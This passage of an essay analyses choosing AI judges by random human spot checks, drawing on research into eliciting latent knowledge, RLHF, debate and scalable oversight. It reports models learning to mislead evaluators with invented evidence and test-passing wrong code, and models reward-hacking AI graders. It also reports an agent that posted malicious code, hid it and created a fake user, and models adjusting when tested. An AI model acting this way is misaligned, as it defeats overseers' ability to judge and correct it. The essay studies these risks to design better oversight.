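| 10 | 35% | 17% |
| 20 | 12% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.001% |

More checks usually favour the better judge, but on these tasks they make choosing the wrong one more certain. Random mistakes by jurors don't have this effect, because no competing judge can predict them and the true answer still earns the best expected score. Asking more jurors about each item doesn't help either. If each juror has a 60% chance of getting a hard item wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of nine 73% of the time.

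The predictor can win without matching jurors perfectly. Suppose jurors are right on 90% of items, the truth-teller is right on 95% whether or not jurors are, and the predictor matches jurors on 88%. The truth-teller then matches jurors on 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%, or 86%, so it scores lower than the predictor. But the predictor is right on only about 80% of items. If the two judges' errors are otherwise unrelated, the predictor wins about 66% of the time with 100 checks, 91% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000.

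A competitor can build a predictor of juror answers without intending to. If they tune a judge on published juror answers, they will keep whatever raises the score, including changes that copy the jurors' mistakes.

A perfect predictor of jurors' answers is wrong whenever the jurors are. This isn't a problem for an organiser who only wants to know what jurors think. Questions of value, such as which software project matters more, may have no truth beyond people's opinions. But a juror's quick answer can still differ from the one they would give after a day of reading about both projects, and the predictor will give the quick one.

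### The vault and the camera

The distinction comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by carrying out plans too complicated for people to follow. People see only the camera footage. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or the AI might find a plan that makes the camera show a diamond whatever has happened to the real one.

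The AI's developers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train a part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer such questions. People watch the footage and supply the training answers. Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a better training score than the direct translator.

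The two reporters, the truth-teller and the predictor, tie even when the labels are perfect, and this worries Christiano and colleagues more than labelling errors do. Developers can label only situations that people understand, but they want to use the reporter in situations that people don't. A contest over a fixed list of items is safer. If jurors check a random sample and the two reporters tie on all of it, they probably agree on nearly all the unchecked items too. The problem arises again if the winner is then used on new and harder questions.

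Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to handle labelling errors. One is to have an AI critic point out how a person might be mistaken, then penalise an answer only if the person is confident that another answer is clearly better. In a contest, organisers could drop the checks on which the critic makes jurors unsure. This would remove much of the predictor's advantage, but wouldn't give the truth-teller an advantage.

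To give the truth-teller an advantage, organisers need items whose answers they know but a typical juror would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault in a way that would fool other people, and then label the footage. A grant programme could similarly insert a false claim into an otherwise real application. The predictor would accept the false claim and lose the point.

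Their objection to this method is that a reporter could instead learn to simulate a better-informed person who thinks of every trick people know. That reporter would still miss tricks that no person could understand. Most grant applications are well within human understanding, so planted errors could be useful there, provided the judges can't recognise them as planted.

### How training can mislead evaluators

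Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make an AI system better at convincing people without making it better at the task. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They had people evaluate the work of two small language models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for writing programs, before and after this training.

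For the passages, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Training replaced human ratings with one of two reward models for the passages and with the two simplest tests for the programs.

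| | Passages, reward from a specialised model | Passages, reward from general chatbot ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate of evaluators, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Overall error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one of the three tests, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so the errors didn't come from reduced effort. The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that were wrong but passed every test the evaluators tried. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be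 fooled in the same way.

In a well-run judging contest, jurors answer the items without seeing the judges' answers or arguments, which prevents the most direct version of this problem. The items themselves are harder to protect. An applicant can use a model trained on human approval to write a grant application, and jurors will read that application when they label it. The predictor will then learn to reward whatever persuaded them.

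AI graders are open to the same kind of manipulation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI grader as the reward. The model's scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the grader's errors. A competitor with unlimited access to a grader could learn to exploit its errors too.

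### Spending more on fewer checks

The best reply to all this is that sparse checks can be slow. An organiser who can't spend an hour on each of a million decisions may still be able to spend a day on each of a hundred.

Suppose the organisers have $30,000 and pay jurors $60 an hour. That buys 500 hours, which they can divide into 10,000 three-minute answers or 100 five-hour investigations. They are choosing between the truth-teller that is right on 95% of items and the predictor that matches quick jurors on 88%. With 10,000 quick answers, the predictor is almost certain to win. If five hours are enough for jurors to get every item right, then with 100 investigations the truth-teller wins more than 99.9% of the time. With only 20 investigations, it would still win about 92% of the time.

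This reverses the earlier advice to have jurors judge new items instead of judging old ones more carefully. That advice holds when jurors' mistakes are random, because extra items average them out. But extra items reinforce mistakes that jurors share.

Competitors would adapt by predicting the careful jurors instead. But if careful jurors share mistakes on only 2% of items, a competitor that predicts their answers perfectly is wrong on only 2%. Better checks therefore limit how often the winner is wrong, even if telling the truth never becomes the winning strategy.

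The organisers can also save most of the money by investigating only the items on which the leading judges disagree. In the example, the two judges disagree on about 23 of 100 checked items. Investigating those costs $6,900 and separates the judges as well as investigating all 100 would. Christiano and colleagues similarly propose relabelling the few examples that have the most influence on training. But the organisers need to investigate every disagreement, because if they look only at those that count against their favourite judge, they will correct only the mistakes that lower its score.

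More time does seem to help on the tasks in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. Three to five of these people determined the answer to each question about a passage. Others wrote an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 for each program. The misled evaluators mostly lacked time and tools rather than the ability to find the answer.

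For other tasks, the best check is to wait for the outcome. A funder can see a year later whether a project delivered what it promised, and a forecast can eventually be compared with what happened. Persuasive writing has less influence on these outcomes, but they arrive too late to help choose this year's judge. They also cover only the option chosen, so a funder never learns what a rejected project would have done with the money.

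### Whether AI assistance makes people better judges

Some items are too hard for even a patient juror, so researchers have studied how AI systems can help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, which they call *scalable oversight*. In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

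A single AI assistant can also mislead people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to AI systems, in sessions of about 11 minutes. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for its assigned answer, which was correct half the time. In others, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers, and the person could question both.

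Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser's average effect was small because it moved many people in each direction. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 75% switched when the adviser argued for the right one, and about half of those who began with the right answer switched when it argued for the wrong one.

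The comparison is unfair to the single adviser, because a real one would probably be right more than half the time. If people responded to it in the same way, an adviser right on more than about 70% of claims would have beaten debate. But jurors would then copy the adviser's mistakes, which is also a weakness of Verdict's AI suggestions. Two debaters built from one model avoid this problem only if one exposes the other's mistakes.

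A larger experiment also favours debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on obscure scientific and technological developments. They balanced each group so that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser again made no significant difference.

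The improvement is large, but 57.6% accuracy is poor on questions with two possible answers. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so people who had read a debate may still have done no better than guessing. Labels this inaccurate would be of little use for choosing a judge.

Combining several people's answers improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Letting people discuss the question with each other did not improve accuracy further. Among people who had read debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for the most confident 28% of judgements. An organiser could keep only the confident labels, but would then be checking an easier set of items.

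AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a more positive result for weaker AI judges on tasks with verifiable answers. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that the mixed results are partly due to differences in what the judge can see. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when judge and debaters had the same information.

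### When debaters use rhetoric

Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. The evidence stayed the same, but in most of the debates one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to influence how people read what followed.

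The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. That is about as large as the gain from debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so tricks in ordinary debates may be weaker. They used only four stories, and no single kind of trick had a statistically significant effect.

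Debaters can learn such tricks during training without anyone asking for them. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, the AI grader stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the grader favoured longer objections. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped.

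Organisers who use debate should supply both debaters themselves, limit the length of the arguments and remove needless rhetoric. Competitors shouldn't argue for their own answers, because they would benefit from persuading the juror whether or not they were right.

An overseer's ability may matter more in a debate than the debaters' ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems of different abilities, and no people, oversee one another in four games. In the debate game, more capable overseers did better on most of the question sets, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

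Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. They allowed for chains in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The debate figure is barely above chance, since an overseer that picked one of the two sides at random would be right half the time. It also depends on the assumption that the debaters really oppose each other, and capable ones might cooperate to deceive the overseer.

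For now, the evidence supports giving jurors time, tools and access to sources before giving them a debate. Debate is more promising where a juror would otherwise have to rely on one AI adviser. None of these experiments tested whether assisted jurors choose a better judge in a contest.

### Whether agreement shows alignment

Mehta argues for the scheme on the grounds that it gives power only to AI that accurately predicts its operators' decisions. Taken literally, that describes the predictor. If a company wants an AI that gives the right answer when its executives are wrong, the scheme would select against that AI.

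A perfect record of agreement with human checks can even be a warning sign. Suppose executives make predictable mistakes on 10% of decisions, and a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model always predicts what the executives will decide and a 90% chance that it always gives the correct answer. If the model then matches the executives on 20 checks in a row, the chance that it is predicting their decisions rises to 48%, because a model that always gave the correct answer would match them on all 20 only 12% of the time. After 50 matches in a row, the chance rises to 96%.

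Agreement is even weaker evidence of what a model is trying to do. One model may match the executives because it is trying to help them, and another because that is how it can gain control of the budget. If the two give the same answers on every checked item, the checks can't distinguish them, however many there are. The models may differ only on a question that random checks almost never include, such as whether to replace the model itself. Past agreement is good evidence only of how a model behaves on similar questions under similar conditions.

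Christiano, whose definition of alignment Mehta uses, was much more pessimistic at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the underlying worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a UK AI Security Institute safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

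These warnings are about agents that act in the world and models far more capable than a contest for dividing grants needs. They matter more for Mehta's company, where the winning model stays in use and may have tools. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view as follows: better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Spot checks are one kind of grader, so they could be worth improving now and still not be enough later.

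Defenders of the scheme can answer that it doesn't depend on knowing a judge's aims. Each judge has limited power and the contest repeats, so a bad judge can do only so much harm before a rival replaces it. This is a good answer when people can recognise the harm. Suppose a company runs a contest every month, and the winner wrongly favours one department on 5% of items. If jurors check 20 random items a month, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one such mistake in the first month and 87% within two. They would need several to see the pattern, but they would probably find enough within the year.

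If jurors share the blind spot that the judge exploits, they will find nothing wrong, and each new contest will select another judge that exploits it. Replacing the winner also helps little if the runner-up runs on the same commercial model. Limits on a judge's power still help in both cases because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A company can cap the money a judge may move in a month, keep it from deciding anything about its own replacement, and give it no tools except one for submitting answers.

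### Small mistakes and grave ones

How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a judge moderates a million forum posts and gets 2% wrong. If each mistake costs about $1 in annoyance and appeals, the total is $20,000, and a judge that gets 3% wrong costs $10,000 more. Average accuracy is the right measure here, and a few hundred careful checks can estimate it well enough.

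Suppose the judge approves or blocks a million commands on a company's computers, and 100 of those commands would destroy customer data. A judge that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time, but average accuracy is almost irrelevant if one wrong approval could ruin the company. A hundred random checks have only about a 1% chance of including even one of the destructive commands.

Engels and colleagues point out that other dangerous technologies must meet numerical limits. The United States requires a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a rate of core damage below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. Showing that a judge meets a limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks without a failure, and would also require jurors who almost never err. If jurors are wrong on 1% of those checks, they will make about 300 mistakes, which would hide the three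 or so real failures.

High-stakes decisions are often rare enough for people to make themselves. AI judges can screen the commands, and a person can review any that at least one judge flags. If the judges flag 1,000 commands in a million and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 500 hours. Every judge could still miss a destructive command, and shared errors make this more likely than it would be if the judges erred independently.

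Small decisions can also do lasting harm when nobody notices the mistakes. A grant programme can correct an overpayment in the next round only if somebody notices it. If jurors, judges and applicants all overrate polished applications, the programme may misallocate a little money every year without receiving a complaint. The scheme is safest for small decisions whose mistakes show up later, as when users report spam or a forecast turns out wrong.

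Using spot checks to choose an AI judge is least suitable for serious decisions that people judge badly even with time and help, because neither spot checks nor human review will catch the mistakes. It is better to limit the harm a mistake can do. For example, a company can keep deleted data for thirty days, and a funder can pay a large grant in instalments. Either may cost less than the checks needed to trust the judge.
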